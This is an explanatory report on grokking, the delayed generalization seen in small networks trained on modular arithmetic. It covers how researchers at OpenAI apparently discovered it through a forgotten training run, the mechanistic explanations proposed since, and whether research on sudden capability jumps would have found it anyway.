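# Grokking as an accidental discovery, and whether research on sudden capability jumps would have found it anyway

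## What is grokking, and what counts as a sudden jump in capability?

Grokking is a pattern in the training of neural networks. A network memorizes its training examples, keeps failing for a long time on examples it has not trained on, and then gets nearly all of those right too. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), five researchers then at OpenAI, reported the pattern in *Grokking* in January 2022, in very small networks doing arithmetic. The name comes from a verb that the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein coined for an understanding so complete that observer and observed merge. By Power's later account, retold in Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, the team found the effect because someone went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run.

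Other researchers study sudden jumps in what AI systems can do, many because such jumps worry them. Would they have found grokking without the forgotten run? Answering that requires defining some terms first.

### A partly filled table

Take addition on a clock face, which mathematicians call addition modulo 12. Two hours after eleven o'clock it is one o'clock, so 11 + 2 = 1. With 0 standing for twelve, the complete table of sums has 12 × 12 = 144 cells. Suppose someone fills in 72 of them at random and leaves the others blank. One corner might look like this:

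| + | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **9** | 10 | ? | 0 | 1 |
| **10** | 11 | 0 | ? | 2 |
| **11** | ? | 1 | 2 | ? |

The 72 filled cells are the *training set*, the examples a network learns from. The 72 blanks are the *held-out set*, whose answers the experimenter uses only to check the network. The share of blanks the network gets right is its held-out accuracy, also called validation or test accuracy. Blind guessing would score one in twelve, or about 8%.

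Anyone who recognizes a clock can fill in the blanks immediately, but the network can't rely on that knowledge. Power and colleagues gave their network each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 3 comes after 2, and the names of twelve fruits would have worked just as well. The network has to learn any structure in the table from the filled cells.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In one *training step*, the computer runs a batch of training examples through the function, calculates a *loss* (a measure of how far the outputs are from the right answers) and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An *epoch* is one full pass through the training set. If the training set is 72 cells from the clock table and a batch holds 36, an epoch takes two steps, and a run of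 10,000 steps goes over the same cells 5,000 times.

A network can get all 72 right either by storing 72 separate answers or by finding the rule. Its score on the training set is the same either way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with addition modulo 5, where a lookup table and the rule both have zero loss on three training sums, but only the rule gives an answer for a fourth. A network is *overfitting* when it fits its training examples but does poorly on unseen ones.

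Practitioners have two common defenses against it. One is *early stopping*: watch the held-out set during training and end the run when performance there stops improving. The other is *weight decay*, a training rule that steadily shrinks the parameters and so favors solutions with small weights. In the form Zhao gives, training then minimizes

loss + (λ/2) × (sum of the squared weights),

where λ sets how hard the rule pulls. In most of their experiments Power and colleagues set the strength to 1 and the learning rate, which scales the size of each step, to 0.001. In the usual implementation those settings take a thousandth off every weight at every step, so a weight that does nothing to reduce the loss halves in about 700 steps.

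### The two curves

Grokking shows up in a plot of training accuracy and held-out accuracy against the number of training steps. In the best-known example, Power and colleagues trained a network of fixed size on division modulo 97, using the same half of the 9,312 possible equations throughout. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy showed very little sign of rising until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to reach the same level. At the paper's usual batch size of 512, the network needed roughly 110 passes through the training set to memorize it, and on the order of 110,000 passes to reliably solve equations it had not trained on.

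Early stopping based on held-out loss would have ended the same run about one ten-thousandth of the way through. That loss began to climb at about step 100 and kept climbing until about step 100,000.

Zhao defines the grokking delay using an accuracy threshold, say 99%. If *t*<sub>train</sub> is the first step at which training accuracy reaches the threshold and *t*<sub>test</sub> is the first step at which held-out accuracy does, the delay is the ratio *t*<sub>test</sub> / *t*<sub>train</sub>, which is roughly 1,000 for the division run. Zhao concedes that this number is crude, because moving the threshold from 95% to 99% can change it and because a ratio ignores the shape of the curves. Held-out accuracy that rises slowly throughout training may reach the threshold very late and give a large ratio, but Zhao would not call that grokking. Grokking also requires a long plateau during which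 the network has memorized its training examples but still does poorly on everything else.

The rise at the end of the plateau is less sudden than it looks in most plots. Researchers usually draw these curves on a logarithmic axis, where the stretch from 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps takes up no more room than the stretch from 100 to 1,000. In the division run, held-out accuracy rose over that last stretch, which is about nine tenths of the run. Other runs climb faster. But the delay before the rise matters more to the definition than the speed of the rise, and an experimenter who stopped training early would miss it.

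### What a jump is a jump along

A *sudden capability jump* is an ability that smaller or less trained models lack and that appears sharply past some threshold. Most of the literature calls such abilities "emergent", after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which is about the networks, trained on huge quantities of text, that run today's chatbots. It defines an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, points out that this definition leaves out suddenness and unpredictability, which the paper's argument relies on. The definition would also cover steady change, such as a child growing until he can reach a shelf.

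Zhao considers a claim of emergence incomplete unless it specifies a series of models, a set of questions and a way of scoring the answers. The scoring alone can produce a jump if a skill improves smoothly but the test records only pass or fail. Researchers dispute how much of the reported evidence this explains. The series of models is more basic than the scoring or the questions because it determines what goes on the graph's horizontal axis, for which there are at least three candidates.

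A sudden jump in capability can appear on a curve plotted against training time, model size or amount of data. On a training-time curve, each point is the same network after more steps. On a model-size curve, each point is a separate network with a different number of parameters. On a data curve, each point is a separate run on a training set of a different size.

Grokking is a jump in ability during training, with the data and the model fixed. Most reported jumps in large language models occur as scale increases. Each point in Wei and colleagues' graphs is a separate, finished model. In one graph, the score of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on a test of short arithmetic stays close to zero through several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rises sharply at the version with 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues plotted ability against computation and, in a second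 set of graphs, against the number of parameters. They found that the curves have similar shapes, because developers had mostly increased the two together. They did not plot ability against the amount of data, since many families of models use the same number of training examples at every size. A typical "emergence" graph therefore compares a small model with a large one at the end of training and does not show how either model's ability changed during training.

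Even so, the axes are not independent, because the same experiments can produce a jump on any of them. Power and colleagues also varied the share of the table in the training set, for a task built on the ways of reordering five objects. Between 25% and 30%, each percentage point they removed raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%, which compounds to a factor of five to eight over the whole range. An experimenter who always stops at the same step will therefore find that networks with slightly too little data fail and networks with slightly more succeed, and may report a threshold in data when the underlying event is a delay in time. Size behaves similarly. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), a study of small networks learning modular division, locates a model size at which grokking begins.

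In language models, the effect of training longer is hard to separate from the effect of seeing more data. The clock table is *repeated data*, one fixed set of examples shown over and over. Language models train mostly on *streaming data*, with fresh text at nearly every step, so a model that has trained longer has also seen more text. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that the main phase of a language model's training also has no natural held-out set for any particular skill. To look for a delay in learning grammar, they had to build a substitute by sorting test sentences according to whether their key phrases had occurred in the training text.

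Not every jump during training is grokking, either. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained small language models and saw the probability of a correct answer jump from one saved snapshot to the next. They distinguish this "abrupt learning" from grokking. In abrupt learning, the training loss itself drops after a plateau, because the network could not do the task at all until then. In grokking, the training loss has already bottomed out when the network gets better at examples outside the training set. Someone who tracks only the training loss will therefore probably miss grokking, though they can detect abrupt learning.

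### Research that starts from a threat

*Threat-directed research* starts from a specific feared failure and works back to experiments. In CSET's example, a model past a certain scale suddenly becomes able to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities before anyone has prepared for it. Working backward, a researcher might reason that preparation requires warning, that warning requires some sign that precedes the jump, and that the easiest place to look for such a sign is a small network in which researchers can produce a jump on demand. Somebody could run that experiment this week. *Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey of accounts of how AI could lead to catastrophe, assesses those accounts as a means of generating research projects and deciding which deserve priority.

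*Curiosity-driven research* tries to explain something puzzling, whether or not it involves a danger. Power and colleagues' paper fits this description, judging by its stated motive. Its introduction opens with the old puzzle of why networks with far more parameters than they need generalize at all, and offers small arithmetic tables as a convenient place to study it. The two kinds of research differ in what leads someone to run an experiment, though the same person can do both and the same experiment can serve both.

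Whether research on feared failures would have found grokking anyway matters to people who fund research or choose agendas, because money and attention given to that research are not available for other work. If it would have found the effect within a year or so, the accident mattered little. If not, an agenda made up entirely of such research would have missed an effect that other researchers now use as a test bed for studying how networks learn.

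Grokking is also an easy test for threat-directed research, because an ability that stays absent for a long time and then appears is close to what people who worry about sudden jumps are looking for. Failing to find it would therefore count rather heavily against the method, while finding it would be much weaker evidence that the method can make discoveries that resemble no known fear. A single case is also limited evidence, especially since people remember the accidents that led to discoveries and nobody keeps a list of the training runs that produced nothing.

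### The question

Suppose someone had stopped the run on time and the rest of the field had carried on as it did. The question then has three parts to define.

The two kinds of research most likely to have found grokking anyway are capability evaluation and the study of phase transitions in training. Capability evaluation systematically tests what trained models can do, often to detect dangerous abilities. Phase transitions are short periods of training when a network's behavior or internal structure changes sharply after a plateau. This report counts both kinds of research to the extent that they are motivated by concern about sudden jumps. A researcher without that concern might also have found grokking. That would have shortened the wait for its discovery, but it would not count as a discovery by threat-directed research.

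To count as finding grokking, someone has to train a network on a fixed set of examples, observe held-out accuracy rise from near chance to near perfect long after training accuracy is near perfect, recognize that this is strange, and publish it. A jump in test scores from one model size to the next is not enough, nor is a sudden drop in training loss or an odd curve in a log file that nobody investigates. An explanation is not required, since Power and colleagues did not work out what procedure their networks had learned.

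Asking whether researchers would have found grokking anyway requires a time limit, counted here from January 2022, when the paper appeared. If they would have discovered it independently by the end of 2023, the accident gave the field a modest head start. If they still would not have discovered it by the end of 2026, the field owes its knowledge of grokking to the accident.

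## What happened at OpenAI, and how much of it was an accident?

Power and colleagues do not mention a forgotten training run in their paper. The story comes from a short talk that Alethea Power, the paper's first author, gave in September 2022 at a networking dinner for women in technology at OpenAI's San Francisco office. The transcript, in Girl Geek X's *OpenAI Lightning Talks (Video + Transcript)* (2022), is the closest thing to a first-hand account.

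Power told the audience that networks learning mathematics often memorized their training examples perfectly and then failed every test on new ones. One of Power's coworkers was running such an experiment when he "went on vacation and forgot to stop it". When he came back a week later, the network had learned the task. Power did not name the coworker or give the run's date, settings or task.

Power was on the team but was not the person who forgot. In the talk, titled "If At First You Don't Succeed, Try Try Again", Power used the network's long failure to encourage people without a background in AI to apply for jobs at OpenAI. Power may have simplified the story for that purpose, though there is no particular reason to doubt the main event.

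### Two later versions

Quanta Magazine quoted the talk in April 2024 and added that automatic testing showed the surprising accuracy to the rest of the team, a detail that is not in the transcript. A month earlier, MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* had given a different version. In that version, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, two of Power's co-authors, wanted to know how many sums a language model had to see before it could add any two numbers. They accidentally left some of their experiments running for days rather than hours, found on their return that the models had learned to add, and brought in colleagues to study what had happened. The article does not quote either man.

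These versions are mostly consistent, and in all of them somebody meant to stop training and didn't. "Days" could mean a week, and the coworker on vacation could have been Burda or Edwards, although nobody on the team seems to have confirmed that publicly. The accounts are less clear about whether one run was forgotten or several, and whether the person who returned noticed the result first or his colleagues saw it while he was away. Stephen Welch, who makes educational videos, tried to check the story but could not reach the team, according to the notes to Welch Labs' *The most complex model we actually understand* (2025). The person, task, settings and number of steps therefore remain unconfirmed.

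The team presented a version of the paper at a workshop on mathematical reasoning at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, on May 7, 2021, according to ICLR's *The Role of Mathematical Reasoning in General Artificial Intelligence*. MIT Technology Review's date of "two years ago", which would mean early 2022, is therefore too late. The Math-AI workshop's *Call for Papers* (2021) set deadlines of February 26 for submissions and April 12 for final versions. If the submitted version already described grokking, the forgotten run took place before the end of February 2021. Power, who first came to OpenAI as a trainee a few weeks before the pandemic, recalled releasing the paper about a year after joining the team. That suggests the run took place in the second half of 2020 or very early in 2021, assuming that Power was already on the team at the time and that the release Power recalled was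 the workshop presentation.

The fuller paper followed in January 2022. Its main text still runs to about four pages, the workshop's limit, and most of the detail is in an appendix. January 2022 is a sensible starting date for the counterfactual because the result became widely known then, but people who followed the workshop could have heard of grokking in May 2021. A similar finding from late 2021 would therefore not automatically count as an independent discovery.

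### The experiments in the paper

Power and colleagues tested twelve operations, each of which combines two symbols to give a third. Nine were arithmetic modulo 97, including addition, subtraction, division and some polynomials such as *x*² + *xy* + *y*². The other three used the 120 ways of reordering five objects, which mathematicians call the permutation group S5. Doing one reordering and then another always gives one of the same 120, so S5 has a "multiplication" table much like the clock table, with 120 × 120 = 14,400 cells.

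The team gave the network each equation as a row of five symbols: the first element, the operation, the second element, an equals sign and the answer. They scored it only on the answer. The network was a tiny transformer, the design that underlies modern language models, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that encode the symbols. That was still a lot for this task, since with half the division table in the training set, the network had about 86 parameters for every equation it had to memorize.

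Most runs lasted 100,000 steps. The main question was how much of each table a network needed before it could fill in the rest, which depended heavily on the operation. Operations where order does not matter, such as addition, tended to need less data than closely related ones where it does, such as subtraction. Subtraction and division needed about the same amount, because the network receives only arbitrary symbols and the two tables are almost identical apart from their labels. Every nonzero number modulo 97 is a power of one fixed number, so dividing one by another means subtracting their exponents.

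The network did not generalize on one polynomial, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, within 100,000 steps, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

The team also measured how long networks took to generalize on the S5 multiplication task, raising the limit to 500,000 steps and taking the median of seven runs at each data size. In these runs, as noted earlier, each percentage point of the table (144 equations) removed from a small training set made generalization take 40 to 50% longer. Networks still reached 99% training accuracy in 1,000 to 10,000 steps, and if anything got there sooner with fewer examples. The gap between memorizing and generalizing therefore widens with less data because generalization comes later. With plenty of data, the training and held-out curves rise more or less together.

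Weight decay had the largest effect of the changes the team tried on S5, more than halving the data the network needed compared with most of the alternatives. The reasons involve competition between memorized answers and the rule.

Another experiment tested whether the networks generalized because they had run out of room to memorize. The team replaced the correct answers to some training equations with wrong ones taken from other equations. If the networks had lacked room, they might have learned the rule and ignored the errors. But every network reached 100% training accuracy, so it had learned the wrong answers too. The networks therefore had room to spare, which left their generalization unexplained. Up to 1,000 wrong answers made little difference to accuracy on held-out equations, while larger numbers reduced it substantially.

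### The famous curve was deliberate

Power and colleagues deliberately produced the division curve that made grokking famous, in a separate run from the forgotten one. They turned weight decay off and raised the limit to a million steps, ten times their usual number, "for emphasizing how late into the optimization process the generalization can begin".

The thousandfold delay is therefore an extreme case that the team looked for after it already knew about grokking. Under the usual 100,000-step limit, the delay on S5 could have been at most about a hundredfold, because memorizing alone took at least 1,000 steps. Nobody has published the curve from the forgotten run, so its delay could have been closer to a hundredfold or to a thousandfold.

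The discovery probably didn't require a large accident. Suppose the network trained at ten steps a second, a modest guess for a network this small. A normal run of 100,000 steps would then take a little under three hours, and the million-step run about 28 hours. A week would be enough for six million steps, and even at two steps a second it would cover the longest run in the paper. At the faster speed, someone who forgot to stop the run on a Friday evening would probably have found much the same thing on Monday morning. Researchers forget things over weekends fairly often, so a similar accident was likely to happen to someone else. But it would have led to a discovery only if the rest of the experiment was also suitable.

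### What was already in place

The experiment was well suited to revealing grokking largely because of choices the team had made on purpose. The task had an exact rule and a complete list of questions and answers, part of which the team had set aside for testing. Random guessing would get about 1% of the test equations right. A rise to 100% is therefore very hard to dismiss as noise, whereas a late improvement from 71% to 74% on a set of photographs could easily be mistaken for it.

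For some operations, the training set effectively included some of the held-out answers. The team drew training equations at random from the whole table, so for addition, a held-out sum such as 3 + 5 might have its mirror image, 5 + 3, in the training set. With half the table in training, a network that had learned only that order doesn't matter could get about half of the held-out sums right, but not all of them. This shortcut doesn't work for division, where order matters.

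The team also measured held-out accuracy throughout training. In the talk, Power described this as routine and compared the held-out examples to pop quizzes that the network takes repeatedly without learning from them. Quanta's detail about automatic testing fits that description. A team that tested its networks only once, when it expected to stop training, would have missed the rise.

The run also didn't stop by itself, which may have mattered as much as the vacation. Many training programs end after a fixed number of steps or use early stopping. With ordinary settings, either rule could have ended the run when the network had only memorized its examples, however long the coworker stayed away. The network's small size probably helped too, since someone would likely have noticed a forgotten run on hundreds of expensive processors and shut it down.

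According to the transcript from Girl Geek X, the team then recreated the effect many times and wrote two completely independent implementations of the experiment, with the same result. These checks mattered because the obvious explanation for a network that suddenly answers every held-out question is a bug, most likely one that lets the answers leak into training. Another team might have assumed there was a bug, deleted the run and tried to fix it. OpenAI's team also looked inside the trained networks. In one that had learned modular addition, a two-dimensional plot of the output weights showed the numbers arranged in a circle, even though nothing in the input had indicated that they formed one. OpenAI later published the code so that others could run the experiment.

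Only the extra training time was therefore accidental. It was essential on this occasion, but it would have produced nothing without the held-out table and the continued measurements, and without the follow-up the result might have remained an anecdote.

The forgotten run seems to have begun with a more practical question than the puzzle about generalization that opens the paper. Power's team was trying to teach networks to reason and do mathematics, and Burda and Edwards reportedly wanted to know how many examples it took to learn addition. Their interest in what a model could learn to do was close to a capability evaluator's, although there is no sign that they were worried about the answer. The puzzle probably became the paper's subject after the surprise, though opening with it makes the work look curiosity-driven from the start.

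### Would the team have run it longer anyway?

The S5 measurements show that the number of examples a network needs depends on how long it is trained. If removing each percentage point of data increases training time by 40 to 50%, then doubling the length of every run lowers the amount of data required by about two percentage points. A researcher who repeated the study with longer and longer runs would have got a different answer each time, and would have had a good reason to look at the individual training curves.

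Searching for the smallest sufficient training set also leads toward the conditions where grokking is easiest to see, because it requires testing sets that are barely large enough. Power and colleagues found that late generalization was typical for every operation near that limit. Someone who started with most of the table and gradually removed examples would have watched the delay grow from almost nothing.

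The team might also have discovered grokking through weight decay. It tried weight decay along with several other standard remedies for overfitting, and presumably would have done so without the accident, since its networks were overfitting badly. If its early runs lasted a few hours, they may have been about as long as the 100,000-step runs in the paper. Strong weight decay alone might then have been enough to make some of the networks generalize before anyone stopped the runs.

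But the 100,000-step limit may be a product of the accident. No one has said how long the team's earlier runs were, except that they took hours and that the researchers would normally have given up far sooner. The curves would not have encouraged them to continue, since held-out loss in the division run got worse for about 99,900 steps in a row. Researchers studying data requirements can also easily record a failure without asking whether it is permanent. They would naturally report the best held-out accuracy within the limit for each training set, and that number doesn't distinguish a run that would have succeeded later from one that never would.

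The team's treatment of *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* illustrates the problem. By then its members knew that a network could perform poorly on held-out data for a very long time and still generalize later. They nevertheless stopped at 100,000 steps and reported that the networks had "effectively just memorized the training dataset". They mentioned the limit, and they had to stop at some point, but a team that had never seen grokking would have had even less reason to continue.

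It seems more likely than not that this team would have found the effect within another year or so. It had the right task and measurements, longer runs needed few extra resources, and its research question gave it reason to keep trying small training sets. If it had missed the effect, the most likely reason would be that it used enough data to get good results quickly and then moved on to harder mathematics. Even if it had found the effect, that would not show that researchers worried about sudden jumps would have run the same experiment, because this team was trying to make networks better at arithmetic.

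## Why does the delay occur, and how narrow are the conditions that show it?

Other researchers could have found grokking only by running an experiment that produces a delay. Since 2022, researchers have learned a good deal about which experiments produce one, mostly by asking why a network keeps changing after it gets every training answer right.

### Inside a network that learned to add

The most detailed answer comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained small transformers on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Each training step used the whole training set, so one step was one epoch. With a weight decay of 1, the networks memorized the training set quickly and generalized after about 10,000 epochs. The researchers then worked out what procedure one of the trained networks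 was using.

The network adds by rotating. On an ordinary clock face, 11 is a turn of 330 degrees from the top and 2 is a turn of 60 degrees. Together they make 390 degrees, which points the same way as 30 degrees, or one o'clock. The network does this on a clock with 113 hours. It represents each number *n* by the sine and cosine of an angle *wn*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, and it combines two numbers using identities from school trigonometry:

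cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

It then gives every candidate answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

A single value of *k* would work in principle but would leave little room for error. With *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and an answer one too high would score about −2.

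To check this, the team deleted parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies made the loss much worse. Deleting everything else reduced the loss by 70%, so the parts of the output outside the rule were slightly harmful.

Knowing the five frequencies also let the team measure how much the network's performance depended on them at each point in training. Up to about epoch 1,400, the network only memorized, and the five frequencies played no part. From about 1,400 to 9,400, it gradually built the rotation procedure, a phase the team calls circuit formation. Training and held-out loss both stayed flat for those 8,000 epochs, because the memorized answers still interfered on sums outside the training set. Between about 9,400 and 14,000, the cleanup phase, weight decay removed the memorized answers and held-out loss suddenly fell.

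So the jump came after the network had learned the rule. That makes grokking look less mysterious, but it would not have helped anyone discover it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the internals of AI systems, notes that researchers usually derive measures of this earlier learning from the finished network, then apply them to earlier snapshots. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) tried measuring how wave-like the network's weights are, which doesn't require knowing the answer in advance. This measure rose before networks generalized, but it also rose in every network that never did. Somebody watching a run in 2021 would have seen flat test accuracy and had no good way to tell whether the network was learning the rule.

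### Why the rule wins, and why it wins late

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest account of why a network would replace memorized answers with a rule. A network with perfect training accuracy can still lower its loss by raising the score of the right answer further above the others. That usually takes larger weights, but weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. Training therefore gradually shifts toward internal mechanisms that produce high scores with small weights and away from those that need large ones. The paper calls these mechanisms circuits and describes the first kind as more efficient.

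Memorizing becomes less efficient as the training set grows, since each new example is another thing to store. The rule takes the same amount of weight however many examples there are. Suppose, to simplify, that each stored answer takes one unit of weight and the rule takes 1,000. With 500 training examples, memorizing needs less weight, so training doesn't favor switching to the rule. With 3,000, the rule needs less, and the network should eventually switch to it. The critical size is the number of examples at which the two are equally efficient, which is 1,000 in this case.

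This explains why the network switches, but a delay also requires the rule to be slower to learn than memorization. Varma and colleagues showed this with a simulation in which training adjusted the strength of two ready-made lookup tables, one correct everywhere and the other correct only on the training set. The usual grokking curves appeared when the general table was both more efficient and slower to strengthen. Held-out loss never fell when the general table was less efficient, and it fell immediately when both tables strengthened at the same speed.

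The account also predicted two effects that nobody had reported. If a network has already generalized and training continues on a dataset well below the critical size, the network should go back to memorizing and its held-out accuracy should collapse. Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of memorization and generalization, and show a delayed rise to only partial accuracy. The team found both effects, and in one example of the second, held-out accuracy stopped at 83%. I give these predictions more weight than any fit to the original curves, because many explanations can be made to fit a flat line followed by a rise.

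### Delays without weight decay

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, though, because Power and colleagues turned it off for their million-step division run and the network still generalized. Nanda and colleagues did find no grokking in their own networks without weight decay or some other form of regularization (methods that discourage overfitting).

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trace much of this disagreement to rounding errors. To compute the usual loss, a program takes the exponential of each candidate answer's score and divides the right answer's exponential by the sum of them all. Computers commonly store these numbers with about seven significant digits, so adding a very small number to a large one changes nothing. Once the right answer's score leads a competitor's by about 16, adding the competitor's exponential no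 longer changes the sum. When this is true of every competitor, the computed loss for that example is exactly zero and the right answer no longer produces any training signal.

Networks run into this problem because raising every score by the same factor lowers the loss without changing any answers. Prieto and colleagues found that this scaling dominates training once a network has memorized its examples. It first slows generalization, and eventually the rounding errors prevent it altogether. A network with more training data may generalize before that happens, which is why some networks grok without weight decay and others don't.

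They tested the explanation by changing the arithmetic. Storing the numbers more precisely postponed the stall. Replacing the exponential with a function that grows more slowly let networks trained on 40% of the modulo-113 addition table grok without weight decay, whereas networks using the standard exponential had stayed at chance. The weights grew substantially during this training, so shrinking weights are evidently not necessary for grokking. When they removed the part of each update that only scaled the weights, the networks generalized quickly, without a long period of overfitting first.

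Mehendale and Chopra's results fit this reasonably well. They trained a network with one hidden layer on addition modulo 97, using a squared-error loss, which involves no exponentials. It generalized at about step 12,700 with no weight decay and at about step 13,400 with weight decay of 0.1. Weight decay mattered much more for their transformer, which used the standard loss. At weight decay 1.0, 29 of 30 runs generalized within 25,000 steps, but none of the six runs at 0.1 or 0.3 did.

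Another account concerns the network's features, the quantities it computes from its input on the way to an answer. These features start out random, and the network can often fit its training examples just by reweighting these features, which researchers call lazy training. That fit may not carry over to other examples. Held-out accuracy improves later, when the network starts to learn new features, which researchers call rich training. On this view, the delay is the time the network spends in the lazy phase, which depends on things like the scale of the starting weights.

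Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyze a related split between fast and slow learning in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Each training example has a label of +1 or −1, one weak signal of size ε that always matches the label, and several hundred random numbers unrelated to the label. With 400 examples and 360 random numbers, chance correlations let the model fit the training labels quickly. Its weight on the real signal grows over a time proportional to 1/ε, so this growth takes longer when the signal is weaker. The model is linear in its inputs and groks without weight decay.

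In this model weight decay can even prevent generalization. The contribution of the real signal settles at

1 − λ/(ε*q*),

or at zero if that is negative. Here λ is the strength of weight decay and *q* measures how much of the labels the random numbers cannot account for, about 0.1 in this example. If ε is 0.01, then λ = 0.001 is already enough to bring the result to zero, and the model never learns the signal.

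Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, found a delay in an even simpler model, a plain linear classifier. At first, all the training examples influence where the classifier places the threshold between the two classes. Later, only the few closest to the threshold matter, and if most of those belong to one class, they pull the threshold to the wrong place. The error fades only as the other weights grow, which they do very slowly. However, Vedantam and colleagues count any delay before held-out accuracy settles near its best value, even if accuracy starts out fairly good. That is a weaker requirement than a rise from near chance, so I don't think this result alone shows that plain linear classifiers grok.

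As networks generalize, their weight matrices come to use fewer independent directions. This seems to be an effect of grokking, although a popular hypothesis is that pressure toward this simpler form causes it. Mehendale and Chopra found that the number of directions in their transformer fell most steeply about 900 steps after held-out accuracy had reached 95%. Forcing the matrices to use few directions from the start didn't make the networks generalize sooner, and limiting the matrix that encodes the input numbers in this way stopped 15 of 20 runs from generalizing at all.

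Varma and colleagues' account is probably the best explanation for standard experiments with weight decay, and rounding errors explain many of the failures to generalize without it. But there may be no single cause, since quite different systems can produce the same training and test curves. Grokking seems to require only a fast way to fit the training set, a slower way that also works on new data, and something that keeps changing the model after the fast way has succeeded. This makes it slightly more likely that someone would have found grokking anyway, because more than one kind of experiment could have revealed it.

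### A race between memorizing and generalizing

If grokking depends on memorization being faster than generalization, a network that memorizes slowly shouldn't show it. Yiding Song and Hanming Ye tested this in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, using two-layer transformers of many sizes and half of the modular division table. For each size, they measured how long a network took to generalize and how long it took to memorize an equivalent amount of random data, which has no rule to find.

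Song and Ye first estimated that a network can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. Half of the division table modulo 97 is 4,656 equations, or roughly 31,000 bits at about 6.6 bits per answer. A network with about 39,000 parameters should therefore have just enough capacity to memorize them. They found that networks with more capacity than this still generalized immediately, so grokking did not begin at that size.

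How fast a network memorizes and generalizes turned out to be a better guide to the delay than how much it can store. Larger networks do both faster, but memorization speeds up much more. The table below gives values for two sizes of network learning division modulo 97, calculated from formulas that Song and Ye fitted to their measurements.

| Parameters | Epochs to memorize equivalent random data | Epochs to generalize |
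|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 1,300 | about 290 |
| 170,000 | about 110 | about 160 |

The smaller network should find the rule long before it could have memorized the table, so its two accuracy curves should rise together. The larger network should memorize first. By these formulas, finding the rule and memorizing the table take equally long at around 150,000 parameters. Delays began at smaller sizes than predicted. In all ten runs, networks with about 104,000 parameters took at least two epochs longer to generalize than to fit the training set. Across the ten primes in the main experiment, the predicted size was typically about 48% too high, although the predictions put the primes in almost exactly the right order.

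The formulas also predict that above a certain prime, no network of any size will grok consistently. A larger prime means a larger table, so a network has to be bigger before it can memorize the table quickly. But bigger networks also generalize faster, and above that prime the formulas predict that memorization will not be faster than generalization at any network size. Song and Ye fitted the formulas on primes from 97 to 139 and calculated that the limit would be about 168, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193.

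Song and Ye then trained networks on larger primes. At 193, 197 and 199, none of the network sizes they tried had a delay in all ten runs. The limit was not exactly where they had predicted, since three sizes at 173, one at 181 and one at 191 still had a delay in every run. Some delays also occurred beyond the limit. In the main set of runs at 197, 31 of the 177 that gave a clear result showed a delay of one to six epochs. Consistent delays reappeared at 197 when the networks trained on 40% of the table or less, so the limit applies to networks that train on half the table and is not a property of the primes themselves.

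Song and Ye count a network size as grokking if every run shows any delay, even a single epoch. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), a study of how the choice of learning rule affects what networks learn, requires a gap of at least 500 epochs. In a set of repeat runs that Song and Ye list, the shortest delay at each network size ranged from 0 to 16 epochs, which would have been too short to prompt a paper in 2021. Their method also understates the delay, because they randomly disabled parts of the network when measuring training accuracy but not held-out accuracy, which makes memorization look slower than it was. Still, I read their result as showing when memorization comes before generalization, which is necessary for a long delay but doesn't guarantee one.

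### The same table, very different waits

Papers on grokking report delays in steps or in epochs, and the two counts can differ a lot. Division modulo 97 has 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations, because nothing can be divided by zero. Power and colleagues trained their network on half of them, or 4,656, so at a batch size of 512 an epoch is about 9 steps. The network memorized that half in 1,000 steps, or about 110 epochs, and took a million steps, or about 110,000 epochs, to generalize.

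Song and Ye used half of the same table, the same batch size and some networks of similar size, yet the delays in their repeat runs at this prime were tiny. Among other differences, they used strong weight decay, while Power and colleagues used none. Song and Ye also stopped every run by epoch 5,000, which is 50,000 steps because their program includes the small leftover batch in each epoch. That limit would have ended the famous division run while held-out accuracy was still flat. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), which proposes a way to speed up grokking, shows a transformer learning division modulo 97 in about 79,000 steps, so the task alone evidently doesn't determine the length of the delay.

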